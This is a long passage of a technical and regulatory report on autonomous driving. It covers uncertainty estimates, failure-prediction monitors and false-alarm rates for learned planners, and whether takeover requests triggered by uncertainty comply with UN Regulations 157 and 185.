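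The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new scene could equally have been one of the calibration scenes. New road conditions violate this assumption. If the calibration drives included no unmarked closures, for example, the guarantee does not cover them. Marques and colleagues tested on scenarios absent from the calibration data, and a version without the extra weighting flagged only 77.5% of unsafe paths instead of the intended 90%. The weighting brought the figure back up in this experiment, but it does not restore the guarantee.

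Even in unchanged conditions, engineers can easily overestimate how much calibration data they have, because consecutive moments of one driving session share the same road, weather and traffic. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) therefore treats each session as one data point, taken from its worst moment. With this method, a useful 90% guarantee needs at least 9 sessions, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999.

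*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes violations of the exchangeability assumption as common, and researchers have proposed ways to correct for them. The method in *When Environments Shift* (2026) measures a condition such as traffic density while the system is running, generates synthetic data for that density, and recalibrates. The method helps only with changes that engineers can name and measure in advance.

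Another fix is to keep updating the monitor after deployment. In tests with robot arms, the method in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) kept false alarms at 10–12% just after conditions changed, close to the 10% target, but it did worse when several changes combined. In a car, such a monitor would face the same approval problem that already rules out planners that learn in use.

### Models trained to predict the planner's failures

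The most direct method is to collect a planner's failures and train a second model to recognise what comes before them. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) used this method to predict failures two seconds ahead, and found that easier than predicting the correct driving decision. The system reduced failures by switching to manual driving when a failure seemed likely, but the illustrated results allow manual driving for 25% of the time, which is too much for a car meant to let its driver watch films.

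*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) used recordings from BMW test cars to train models that predict failures. The models learned to distinguish uneventful driving from the seconds before the automated system disengaged, either by itself or because the test driver intervened. Models trained separately on the car's motion, planned paths and camera images were 79%, 80% and 85% accurate, respectively, and combining them raised accuracy to 89%. The combined model predicted over 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false-positive rate just under 15%.

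*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022) describes an earlier version that used 14 hours of driving and did slightly worse. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* reports more than 2,600 disengagements in just over six months of BMW test drives.

Seven seconds is close to what a distracted person needs to take over, so this is one of the few methods that could help a fallback user. But if the 15% false-positive rate applied to every ten-second stretch of driving, the car would raise 54 false alarms an hour. According to TUM (2021), the Munich university where Kuhn did the research, the technique can recognise only situations like those it has encountered before.

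Disengagements are also an imperfect record of failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites simulations by Google and Waymo in which only about one in five manual disengagements would have ended in a collision. A predictor trained on disengagements therefore partly predicts when test drivers become nervous rather than when the planner fails.

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary drivers, also shows how easily a predictor can look better than it is. It analysed 1,793 occasions when people took back control from level 2 driver assistance. At one false alarm an hour, the best model detected 28% of takeovers, but its inputs included the pedals and steering wheel, so it could detect drivers who were already taking over. When the researchers removed those signals and used only data from at least a second before the driver acted, detection fell to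 2% or less. Many of these drivers may have taken over for reasons unrelated to the planner, so this result does not show that planning failures are unpredictable.

Simulators avoid this problem because they record the planner's own errors. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained monitors for three end-to-end planners, UniAD, VAD and DriveTransformer. Each monitor uses the planner's internal representations of other road users, the road and the car's intended motion to estimate the risk of a failure within two seconds, such as a collision, running a red light or stop sign, or leaving the route.

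On new routes, with the alarm threshold fixed in advance, the monitors detected 69–72% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.7–6.4% of the moments that did not precede a failure. When they detected a failure, they gave about 1.6 seconds of warning on average. At 100 km/h, the car covers 44 metres in that time. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² would slow it to about 54 km/h after 1.6 seconds, and to about 28 km/h by the end of those 44 metres, which could save a life. A person would be little help, because people in the pooled takeover experiments took 2.7 seconds on average just to touch the controls.

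A monitor may not need access to the planner's internals, so an outside assessor could build a useful one without the manufacturer opening up its model. Advani and colleagues trained one model on VAD's internal representation and another on only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path. The second model was better at predicting which paths would stray more than 2 metres on average from the human driver's, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.87. Adding the internal data to its inputs brought no clear improvement. Liang, Lou and colleagues likewise found that a simple measure of how much the plan kept changing detected 60% of failures on DriveTransformer's original test routes, while their own monitor detected 44%.

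But these scores can overstate how well a monitor predicts failure. For plans that ended up pointing in the wrong direction, Advani and colleagues again measured an AUROC of 0.92, largely because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. When only sharp turns were compared, every monitor performed close to chance.

| Study | What it predicted | Time ahead | Detected | False alarms |
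|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Disengagements of BMW test cars | 7 s | Over 86% | Under 15% of uneventful samples |
| Marques and colleagues, with Qwen | Simulated collisions | Up to 2.5 s | 89.6% | 51.8% of safe scenes |
| Liang, Lou and colleagues, new routes | Simulated planner failures | About 1.6 s | 69–72% | 2.7–6.4% of moments |
| Wang and colleagues, driver inputs included | Real drivers taking over | Up to 3 s | 28% | One per hour |

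### When to hand over

The system should hand over when the expected loss of continuing exceeds the expected loss of a handover. Let *p* be the probability that the planner fails if it continues, and *L* the loss if it does. A handover has a small fixed cost *c*, because it interrupts someone, and a probability *q* of causing an equally bad failure because the person is not ready. The system should then hand over when

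*pL* > *c* + *qL*, or equivalently *p* > *q* + *c*/*L*.

If a failure is 10,000 times as bad as an interruption and one handover in 1,000 goes badly wrong, the system should request a takeover whenever the planner's chance of failing exceeds 0.11%. At a 1% chance of failure, it should therefore request one, even though 99 out of 100 such requests will turn out to have been unnecessary.

The probability *q* rises steeply as time runs out. With 1.6 seconds left, it may be close to 1, in which case handing over would make no sense. The car can also slow down or stop by itself, so the full rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. At the unmarked closure, that will often mean braking first, whether or not the car also alerts the person.

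To apply the rule, developers need estimates of *p* that are accurate at around one in 1,000. Mao and colleagues achieved a calibration error of 0.116, about a hundred times the threshold in this example. Developers can avoid estimating *p* by choosing how many failures they are willing to miss and setting the alarm threshold to match, as Filos and colleagues did, but this method doesn't account for the harm false alarms cause.

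The planner must also use the uncertainty sensibly. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes a simulated failure of openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. The sun blinded the camera. The perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planner mishandled that uncertainty and accelerated into the car.

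### Why most requests would be false

Even a very good monitor raises mostly false alarms if failures are rare enough. At 100 km/h, a car takes 100 hours, or 36,000 ten-second windows, to cover 10,000 km. Suppose the planner would fail in one of those windows. A monitor that detects 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other windows will produce, on average, 0.9 true takeover requests and about 36 false ones, so only about 2.4% of its requests are justified.

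Someone who drives 10,000 km a year would get a false request about every ten days and a real one about once a year. The false ones would at least provide practice, but they would also teach the person that the warning usually means nothing. Detecting every failure would barely change the proportion, raising it to 2.7%. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

| False alarms, share of windows | False requests per 10,000 km | Share of requests that are justified |
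|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5,400 | 0.02% |
| 5% | 1,800 | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 20% |
| 0.0025% | 0.9 | 50% |

Kuhn's false-positive rate is close to the one in the top row. The rate for Liang, Lou and colleagues' monitors is close to the one in the second row, but the comparison is rough because their rate counts moments instead of ten-second windows. For half of all requests to be justified, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in 40,000 windows. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 33,000 km of driving without a false alarm.

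The assumed rate of one failure per 10,000 km is not absurdly optimistic, given that the 2019 openpilot simulations produced a near-certain collision about once every 2,000 km. As planners improve, the share of justified requests falls unless the monitor improves as fast. If the planner failed only once in 100,000 km and the monitor stayed the same, 0.25% of requests would be justified.

### When the planner is wrong and confident

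Failures are hardest to catch when the planner chooses a bad path with low uncertainty. At the unmarked closure, the camera images may look like those from any dry afternoon on a motorway. The planners in an ensemble may agree because they all learned from the same recordings that an empty lane is free to use. If the calibration scenes included no closures, the conformal set may contain only "safe". A failure predictor trained without such closures is also unlikely to raise an alarm.

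Before calibration, Qwen classified over 95% of the paths that led to a collision as safe. *SUPER-AD* (2025) shows that overconfident perception can mislead end-to-end planners and notes that these planners cannot compensate when perception is uncertain.

An independent monitor helps because it can be right when the planner is wrong. It may be a rule-based checker with its own sensors, or a separate learned model that judges the planner's path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a monitor for planners that write out their reasoning before choosing a path. A second model checks whether the path matches the reasoning, so it could catch a planner that writes "slow down for the cones" and then holds its speed. Given only the path's coordinates, the monitor had an F1 score of 0.56–0.62, which combines the share of mismatches it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Adding the path's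 position relative to the lanes raised the score to 0.65–0.82. The monitor can't catch a planner whose reasoning and path match but are both wrong, for example one that writes "the lane is clear" when it is blocked and drives on.

How a system combines two monitors matters as much as their quality. Suppose the planner's own score and an independent monitor each detect 90% of failures and raise false alarms in 0.1% of windows, and their errors are unrelated. If either can trigger a request, together they detect 99% of failures but produce 72 false requests per 10,000 km. If a request requires both monitors, they detect 81% of failures with almost no false requests, and about 96% of requests are justified. But if just one in ten false alarms has a shared cause, only 18% of those requests are justified.

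Requiring agreement also means that no alarm sounds when the planner is confidently wrong, because its own uncertainty score stays low. To catch those mistakes, the car must act on the independent monitor alone, including on its false alarms. These disrupt little if the car only eases off the accelerator for a few seconds while it gathers more evidence, but much more if every alarm makes someone put down a phone and take the wheel.

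## Whether handing over on uncertainty would satisfy the rules

A manufacturer might hope to deal with scenes like the unmarked lane closure by having the car request a takeover whenever its uncertainty score passes a threshold. It would then claim that a learned planner that hands over when unsure complies with the rules. The claim holds only if six things are true:

1. The rules accept a high uncertainty score as a reason to hand over.
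2. The score passes the threshold early enough.
3. A person is available and fit to take over.
4. The vehicle reaches a safe state by itself if nobody responds.
5. The manufacturer can defend missed and false alarms in its safety case.
6. Handovers are rare enough that the system still performs the whole driving task in its operational design domain.

UN experts have discussed handovers prompted by police instructions, faults and leaving the design domain. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of their 2026 papers don't mention handovers prompted by uncertainty. Any answer therefore has to be inferred from related provisions, which an approval authority could interpret differently. An authority that wants a common answer can raise the question at the UN's implementation workshops, which run until November 2028 and have invited questions from participants.

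### Is uncertainty a valid reason to hand over?

Regulation No. 157 requires a transition demand for unplanned events such as roadworks and missing lane markings. An inspector could see either of these on the road, but could not see a high uncertainty score. If the planners in an ensemble disagree on a clear, dry road, there may be nothing outside the car to explain the demand. An authority could then conclude that the system had failed to drive in conditions it was approved for.

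However, the definition introduces its examples with "may include", so the list is open. It also leaves the method of detection to the manufacturer. Software that reports missing lane markings usually compares a confidence score with a threshold, and nobody objects to that. By the same reasoning, a planner's uncertainty score would count as another detection method, and the manufacturer would have to show which kinds of scene trigger it. This is an inference, but it fits the technology-neutral approach of the UN rules.

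Two examples support it indirectly. One is the traffic diversion that FAME reproduces from SAE J3016, and the other is the police instructions in the draft UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. In both, the system hands over because a human needs to interpret the scene, not because anything in the car has broken.

Calling the uncertainty a failure instead would not help the manufacturer, because an ordinary failure leads to the same transition demand and the same ten-second wait. Regulation No. 157 counts the "loss of necessary calculation data for the driving path" as a failure, but that poorly describes a planner with low confidence, which still produces a path.

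Regulation No. 185 lets the system start a deactivation procedure, and the October 2026 change requests don't suggest that it may do so only for certain reasons. The first premise is probably true under both regulations, provided the manufacturer can explain what affects the score.

### An unclear obstacle at 130 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h, the highest speed that Regulation No. 157 allows, and detects something in its lane 200 metres ahead that could be a lorry tyre or a flattened cardboard box. The uncertainty score passes the threshold, so the car issues a transition demand. The table shows what happens if the car holds its speed while it waits for the driver.

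| Time since recognition | Distance left | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 200 m | Braking at 4 m/s² would stop the car in 163 m |
| 1.0 s | 163 m | Last moment to stop by braking at 4 m/s² |
| 1.9 s | 130 m | Last moment to stop by braking at 5 m/s² |
| 2.7 s | 102 m | The average participant in the pooled experiments touches the controls; stopping now takes 6.4 m/s² |
| 5.5 s | 0 m | The car reaches the obstacle |
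| 10 s | 161 m past it | Earliest normal start of the stopping manoeuvre |

The 1.9-second mark matters legally because the United Nations defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. A car that waited two seconds for its driver would therefore turn an ordinary stop into an emergency. Paragraph 5.1.4 of Regulation No. 157 forbids a transition demand that endangers anyone, and paragraph 5.1.1 requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid. The system may issue the demand while it brakes but not instead of braking, and it has about one second to start braking.

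Regulation No. 185 has no fixed ten-second wait, but the same physical limits apply. A May 2026 proposal to amend the draft GTR, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, also set a deceleration of 4 m/s² in its entries on falling back to a mitigated risk condition. The October change request to paragraph 4.1.6.2 of the GTR would settle explicitly whether the car must brake without waiting for the driver. Until governments adopt it, an authority has to infer that requirement from the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk.

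A manufacturer could reply that the car should have been travelling more slowly. Regulation No. 157 ties the maximum operational speed to what the sensors can do in current conditions. With 200 metres of warning, a car can hold its speed for ten seconds and then stop at 4 m/s² only if it is going no faster than 60 km/h, which is the limit in the original version of the Regulation. Above that speed, the car has to start braking before the ten seconds are up.

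Now suppose a traffic message reports roadworks 2 kilometres ahead, and the planner has low confidence about the temporary lane layout. At 130 km/h the car is 55 seconds from the roadworks, and it can wait 51 seconds before it has to brake at 4 m/s². The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study of routine handovers took about half that time to take over. A distracted driver could put down a phone, check the mirrors and look at the signs, and the car would still have room to stop if the driver did not take over.

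The second premise therefore depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Maps, traffic messages and weather forecasts can raise the uncertainty score a minute before the car reaches a problem, but a score based on camera images rises only when the problem comes into view. Liang, Lou and colleagues measured 1.6 seconds of warning, which would be far too short for a handover.

### The hardest scenes go to the least prepared person

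For a fallback user in the car, the third premise depends on the rules about being available and "suitably engaged". The engagement rules are in paragraph 6.2.2.3.8.1 of Regulation No. 185. Both sets of criteria are harder to rely on when uncertainty triggers the handover, because these handovers do not happen at random moments.

If a car hands over when its planner is uncertain, the person has to take control in the most confusing scenes of the journey, whereas a handover at a planned exit happens on an ordinary road. Low sun or heavy spray may blind both the person and the camera. Even with a hand on the wheel and both eyes on the road, a person can be no better able than the planner to interpret the scene. Takeover times measured with an obvious hazard are a poor guide to how long someone would need to work out which of three rows of cones marks the open lane.

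People are often good at understanding the scenes that confuse software. A driver who sees a worker waving a flag usually understands what the worker wants, even if they have never seen that arrangement of cones. The system can also help the driver take over, since paragraph 5.1.3 of Regulation No. 157 requires it to manage the demister, wipers and lights so that the driver can resume control at any time.

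So the premise can be true, but a manufacturer can't prove it with tests of routine handovers. Its trials should use the kinds of scene that trigger handover requests. This is also an inference, because the UN criteria cover the person's state and don't mention how difficult the scene is.

### Can an unsure planner stop the car safely?

If nobody responds to the takeover request, the car must stop by itself, under paragraph 5.1.5 of Regulation No. 157 and the equivalent fallback in Regulation No. 185. But the planner whose low confidence triggered the request may also have to drive the car to its stopping place. A planner with low confidence about which lane is open may also have low confidence about whether the hard shoulder is clear.

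Stopping in the lane is easier than merging, though. The car needs to find only the free space directly ahead, and a simple controller with its own sensors can do that without working out the lane layout. Regulation No. 157 requires the system to "manage all situations including failures". It seems to follow that a manufacturer should show that its stopping manoeuvre works even when the planner's estimate of the scene is wrong. A safety case would be weak on this point if the same model chose both the path and the emergency stop.

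The required quality of the stopping place is much less settled. SAE's proposed guidance would make every feature aim for a safe stopping place. In another paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE points out that the Regulation does not define an unsafe stop location. The Regulation also does not require manufacturers to report when a vehicle stops in such a location or conflicts with other traffic on the way there.

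In July 2026 the working group removed the stop location from its guidance on failures to reach a mitigated risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group postponed the question of stopping places that contribute to a later collision. Canada has since asked for the text to list possible resting positions, such as in the lane, on the shoulder and in a parking spot. It also asked for the text to require the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach one. An uncertain planner would then have to choose between those positions instead of stopping wherever it was.

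According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group also dropped an explanation of paragraph 7.3.1.14 because it found that the differences between the two kinds of feature "have not been fully explored". An authority that asks whether a car with a fallback user may stop in a worse place than a car without one will find SAE's proposal, but the discussion is unfinished.

### Defending the alarms

Section 7.3 of Regulation No. 185 requires a safety case, but no provision sets an acceptable rate of missed or false alarms. SAE's proposed guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would judge a performance problem by how often it occurs and how severe it is. The vagueness that carmakers complain about also leaves an assessor who thinks a monitor raises too many alarms with no limit to enforce.

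False alarms are riskier than they look, because each one starts a handover that could go wrong. The illustrative planner fails once in 10,000 km, and its monitor detects 90% of failures and makes 36 false requests over the same distance. If one handover in 1,000 ends in a failure as serious as the planner's own, and the rest prevent any failure the planner was about to make, then the requests prevent 0.9 failures per 10,000 km and cause about 0.04. On these assumptions, the monitor is clearly worth having even though nearly all its requests are false.

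If the planner improves until it fails only once in a million kilometres, while the monitor stays the same, the monitor's requests prevent 0.009 failures per 10,000 km but still cause nearly 0.04, about four times as many. The requests cause as many failures as they prevent when the planner fails about once in 250,000 km, or once in 25,000 km if one handover in 100 goes wrong.

A manufacturer therefore can't reuse its safety argument for a new software version. If the planner improves but the alarm stays the same, handing over to the person can become riskier than leaving the planner in control. The manufacturer could raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor would then miss more of the remaining failures.

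Missed alarms are easier to defend if the safety case does not depend on the monitor alone. A separate checker that stops the car for solid obstacles can catch some of what the uncertainty score misses. But the argument becomes circular if the manufacturer relies on the score and the checker to cover each other's mistakes. An assessor should look for failures that both would miss, such as a closed but empty lane that the planner treats as open with low uncertainty.

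### How often may a system give up?

The sixth premise depends on the words "on a sustained basis" in the definition of an automated driving system. If the car requests a takeover every ten minutes, its user can hardly watch a film, and the system starts to resemble driver assistance with a longer warning. An authority that found no unsafe handovers could still reject the system for failing to manage the situations it was approved for.

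Regulation No. 157 offers the manufacturer some protection. It describes unplanned events as very likely to happen and still calls for a transition demand when they do, so a system must be able to make some requests and still count as performing the whole task. Neither regulation appears to set a maximum for such requests. The limit is therefore a matter of judgement, and the first authorities to decide a case will have a lot of influence.

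A manufacturer might try to avoid the limit by defining the design domain as every place where the planner is confident. The system would then never give up inside its domain, because each difficult scene would automatically fall outside it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that manufacturers have good reason to define the domain precisely, since a loose definition increases the work of validation. A confidence-based domain would reverse that incentive, because it would exclude the scenes that are hardest to validate.

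Defining the operating domain by the software's confidence shouldn't satisfy the rules. Guidance proposed in April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, refers to the domain's "attributes and their respective values". A buyer, an insurer or a police officer can check whether it is raining but can't check whether a neural network is confident. Excluding confidence from these attributes is an inference, but a regulator that accepted confidence as one would give up any independent way of testing the domain.

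A fairer count would separate requests by cause. Suppose a car issues 12 requests in 100 hours: nine at planned exits, two in heavy rain, which the manufacturer has excluded from the domain, and one on a dry motorway inside the domain. Only the last counts against the claim that the system performs the whole task there. Draft guidance would allow confirmatory tests inside the domain, outside it and at its boundary, so an assessor could check whether the car hands over too early.

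### Three designs compared

The table applies the six premises to a supervised level 2 car under Regulation No. 171, an ADSF-1 feature with a fallback user, and an ADSF-2 feature that can request remote assistance. The ADSF entries use the June 2026 text of Regulation No. 185, without the proposed amendments. Every entry is an inference from the texts and is not based on a ruling by any authority.

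| Premise | Driver assistance | ADSF-1 with a fallback user | ADSF-2 with remote assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Uncertainty is a valid trigger | Permitted as an extra warning | Permitted with conditions: the manufacturer explains what the score detects. Unsettled: none of the change requests mentions uncertainty | Permitted with conditions: the system keeps driving. Unsettled: remote assistance has no agreed definition |
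| 2. The trigger comes early enough | Not sufficient: the driver must act without waiting for a warning | Permitted with conditions for roadworks known 2 km ahead; not sufficient for the obstacle at 200 m. Unsettled: how much time is enough | Not sufficient if the car needs the answer to avoid a crash; permitted with conditions if it can slow or stop first |
| 3. A person is available and fit | Permitted with conditions: the car monitors hands, eyes or both | Permitted with conditions: the user is available and suitably engaged. Unsettled: whether gaze and contact with the wheel are enough | Permitted with conditions: trained staff answer. Unsettled: no agreed requirements for them |
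| 4. The car reaches a safe state alone | Permitted with conditions: the car stops if the driver stays disengaged | Permitted with conditions: the fallback works when the planner is unsure. Unsettled: which stopping places are acceptable | The same conditions, with nobody on board to move the car afterwards |
| 5. The alarms are defensible | Permitted with conditions: warnings must not encourage the driver to stop watching | Permitted with conditions: the benefit exceeds the harm from false requests. Unsettled: no numerical limit | Permitted with conditions: the case covers wrong, late and missing answers. Unsettled: no numerical limit |
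| 6. The system performs the whole task | Not sufficient: the driver remains part of the task | Permitted with conditions: few unexplained requests inside the domain. Unsettled: how few | Permitted with conditions: the car doesn't routinely wait in traffic for permission. Unsettled: how often it may wait |
| Overall | Permitted as driver assistance; not sufficient as automated driving | Permitted with conditions, but only where the car can also cope without the person | Permitted with conditions, but only where the car is safe before the answer arrives |

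The question is easiest to answer for driver assistance. The introduction to Regulation No. 171, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, acknowledges that a system may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules when it carries out manoeuvres, and treats the driver's continued involvement as making up for that. A low-confidence warning helps the driver but doesn't remove their duty to watch the road. A manufacturer that advertised the warning as a reason to look away would be claiming level 3 capability for a system approved only at level 2.

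For ADSF-1, the fallback user helps only when there is time to spare. If the car can stop for the obstacle at 200 metres without help, the user's main contribution is to get it moving again. If it can't, requesting a takeover does not make it compliant, so a manufacturer cannot use the fallback user to cover gaps in its planner.

An ADSF-2 car has the same problem in a different form. A remote agent can tell a car waiting behind the cones which lane is open, but the car has to reach that waiting position safely without the agent. The sixth premise is probably the hardest for this design. Smith's objection to cars that pause in a live lane for advice applies to a planner whose threshold makes it wait often. Under draft guidance on paragraph 6.1.2.3, normal interactions, such as joining from a slip road or waiting to turn across traffic, are not unreasonable disruption (GlobalAutoRegs). The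 summary's examples do not include standing still for a remote answer.

### Better uses for the same signal

A takeover request has greater drawbacks than most other ways a car can use an uncertainty score. It interrupts a person and hands them the problem when they have less information about the last minute of driving than the car does. It also takes several seconds to have any effect, while the alternatives start working immediately.

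Slowing down is the most obvious response to uncertainty. A competent and careful driver who can't make out an object ahead slows down until they can, so the general safety benchmark favours the same response. Paragraph 5.1.1.2 of Regulation No. 157 comes close to requiring it, because the system must show anticipatory behaviour towards other road users and minimise risk when a critical situation could develop.

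In the 130 km/h example, two seconds of braking at 4 m/s² slow the car to 101 km/h and leave it 136 metres from the object. It can still stop with 37 metres to spare, and its cameras now have a much closer view. If the object turns out to be a cardboard box lying flat, the car can release the brakes and carry on, and the person watching a film may not notice.

A mediocre monitor is also much more useful for triggering a slowdown than for requesting a takeover. Suppose a false alarm makes the car drive one kilometre at 80 km/h instead of 100, which adds nine seconds to the trip. At 36 false alarms a year, the owner loses about five minutes. A monitor that raised 1,800 false alarms a year would be hopeless for takeover requests, but if it only slowed the car, the owner would lose about four and a half hours a year, which is annoying but bearable. The effect on other people is harder to judge,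 since a car that often slows for no visible reason may annoy the drivers behind it or cause one of them to run into it. At some point the slowing would disrupt traffic unreasonably.

A more cautious plan may avoid even that. The planner could leave a longer gap, stay out of the lane next to a lorry, or merge behind the van instead of ahead of it. These choices are part of the driving task and need no separate legal category. But the planner must use the uncertainty correctly, and the openpilot failure shows that it may not. Caution also has limits, because a planner that is wrong about which lane is closed can still take the wrong lane while driving cautiously.

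Leaving the design domain early works well when uncertainty builds gradually. When rain begins to degrade the camera images, the car can announce that automated driving will end in two minutes, while it still drives well enough to wait for the person to respond. A human handover makes sense here because the person has time and the scene is still fairly simple. If fleet records later show that the planner's uncertainty is often high in a certain condition, such as low winter sun, the manufacturer could remove that condition from the domain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that the rules for changing the domain after certification are unclear. This is unfortunate, because narrowing the domain would be an honest response to evidence of a weakness, and authorities should want to make it easy.

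Stopping is the last resort. It is appropriate for the object at 200 metres if the car still can't identify it after slowing, but not for most of the other alarms. Stopping on a busy motorway creates a new hazard.

These responses can all use the same score, each with its own threshold. A slight rise might lengthen the following gap, a larger one might reduce speed, and a high score that persists for several seconds might start a handover or a stop. The safety case would have to justify each threshold separately, but most false alarms would cause a gentle slowdown instead of a warning sound.

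### Evidence an assessor could request

Britain has found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs). An assessor may therefore have to rely on the general duty to support each claim in the safety case when asking for the following:

- **Lead times.** An average is not enough, because a mean of 12 seconds could conceal a fifth of requests with less than three. The manufacturer should show the whole distribution, measured from the request to the last moment at which the car could still stop comfortably. Failures that the monitor missed belong in it with a lead time of zero.

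- **Calibration in each condition.** Good figures for dry daylight say little about night, spray or roadworks. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor detects more than 90% of failures in one condition, a manufacturer needs 29 failures there and must detect all of them. For five conditions that makes 145 failures, or about 1.45 million kilometres of driving if the planner fails once in 10,000. Much of this evidence will have to come from simulation, so the assessor also needs proof that simulated rain raises the uncertainty score in the same way as real rain.

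- **Alarm rates.** The useful figure is alarms per hour inside the declared domain, divided by cause and by what the car did next. Draft guidance from April 2026 suggests judging test coverage by the environment, the driving skills involved, the type of scenario and the traffic rules, and warns that none of these is adequate alone (GlobalAutoRegs). The same divisions would show whether the alarms cluster in one kind of scene that the manufacturer ought to fix or exclude.

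- **User trials.** Participants should face the scenes that set off real requests, and some should be holding a phone. The results should include those who never responded and those who took over but then drove badly.

- **Analyses of test collisions.** SAE has proposed guidance under which a manufacturer must find the root cause of any collision during its own road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests. If the system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the cause. For this design, the analysis should include the uncertainty score in the seconds before impact. A low score points to a confident mistake, and a high one means that the car's response came too late or was the wrong one.

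- **In-service records.** The reporting rules may miss much of what matters. Guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs covers system failures that reduce a feature's ability to perform the entire driving task, but a planner can be unsure without any failure. An amendment proposed in May 2026 would have visual images cover the seven seconds before and after an event (GlobalAutoRegs). If the event is a collision, a transition demand issued ten seconds earlier would fall outside the recording. An assessor should ask the manufacturer to log the score, the threshold, the request and the outcome every time, including the times when nothing went wrong.

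- **A history of the threshold.** A manufacturer can halve the number of requests overnight by changing one number, without retraining the planner. The change could make a fleet look more capable while more of its failures go unannounced. It seems to follow from the rules on software updates that the threshold is relevant to approval and that the authority should assess any change to it, but the UN group still lists both "software parameter adaptation" and thresholds for updates as future work.
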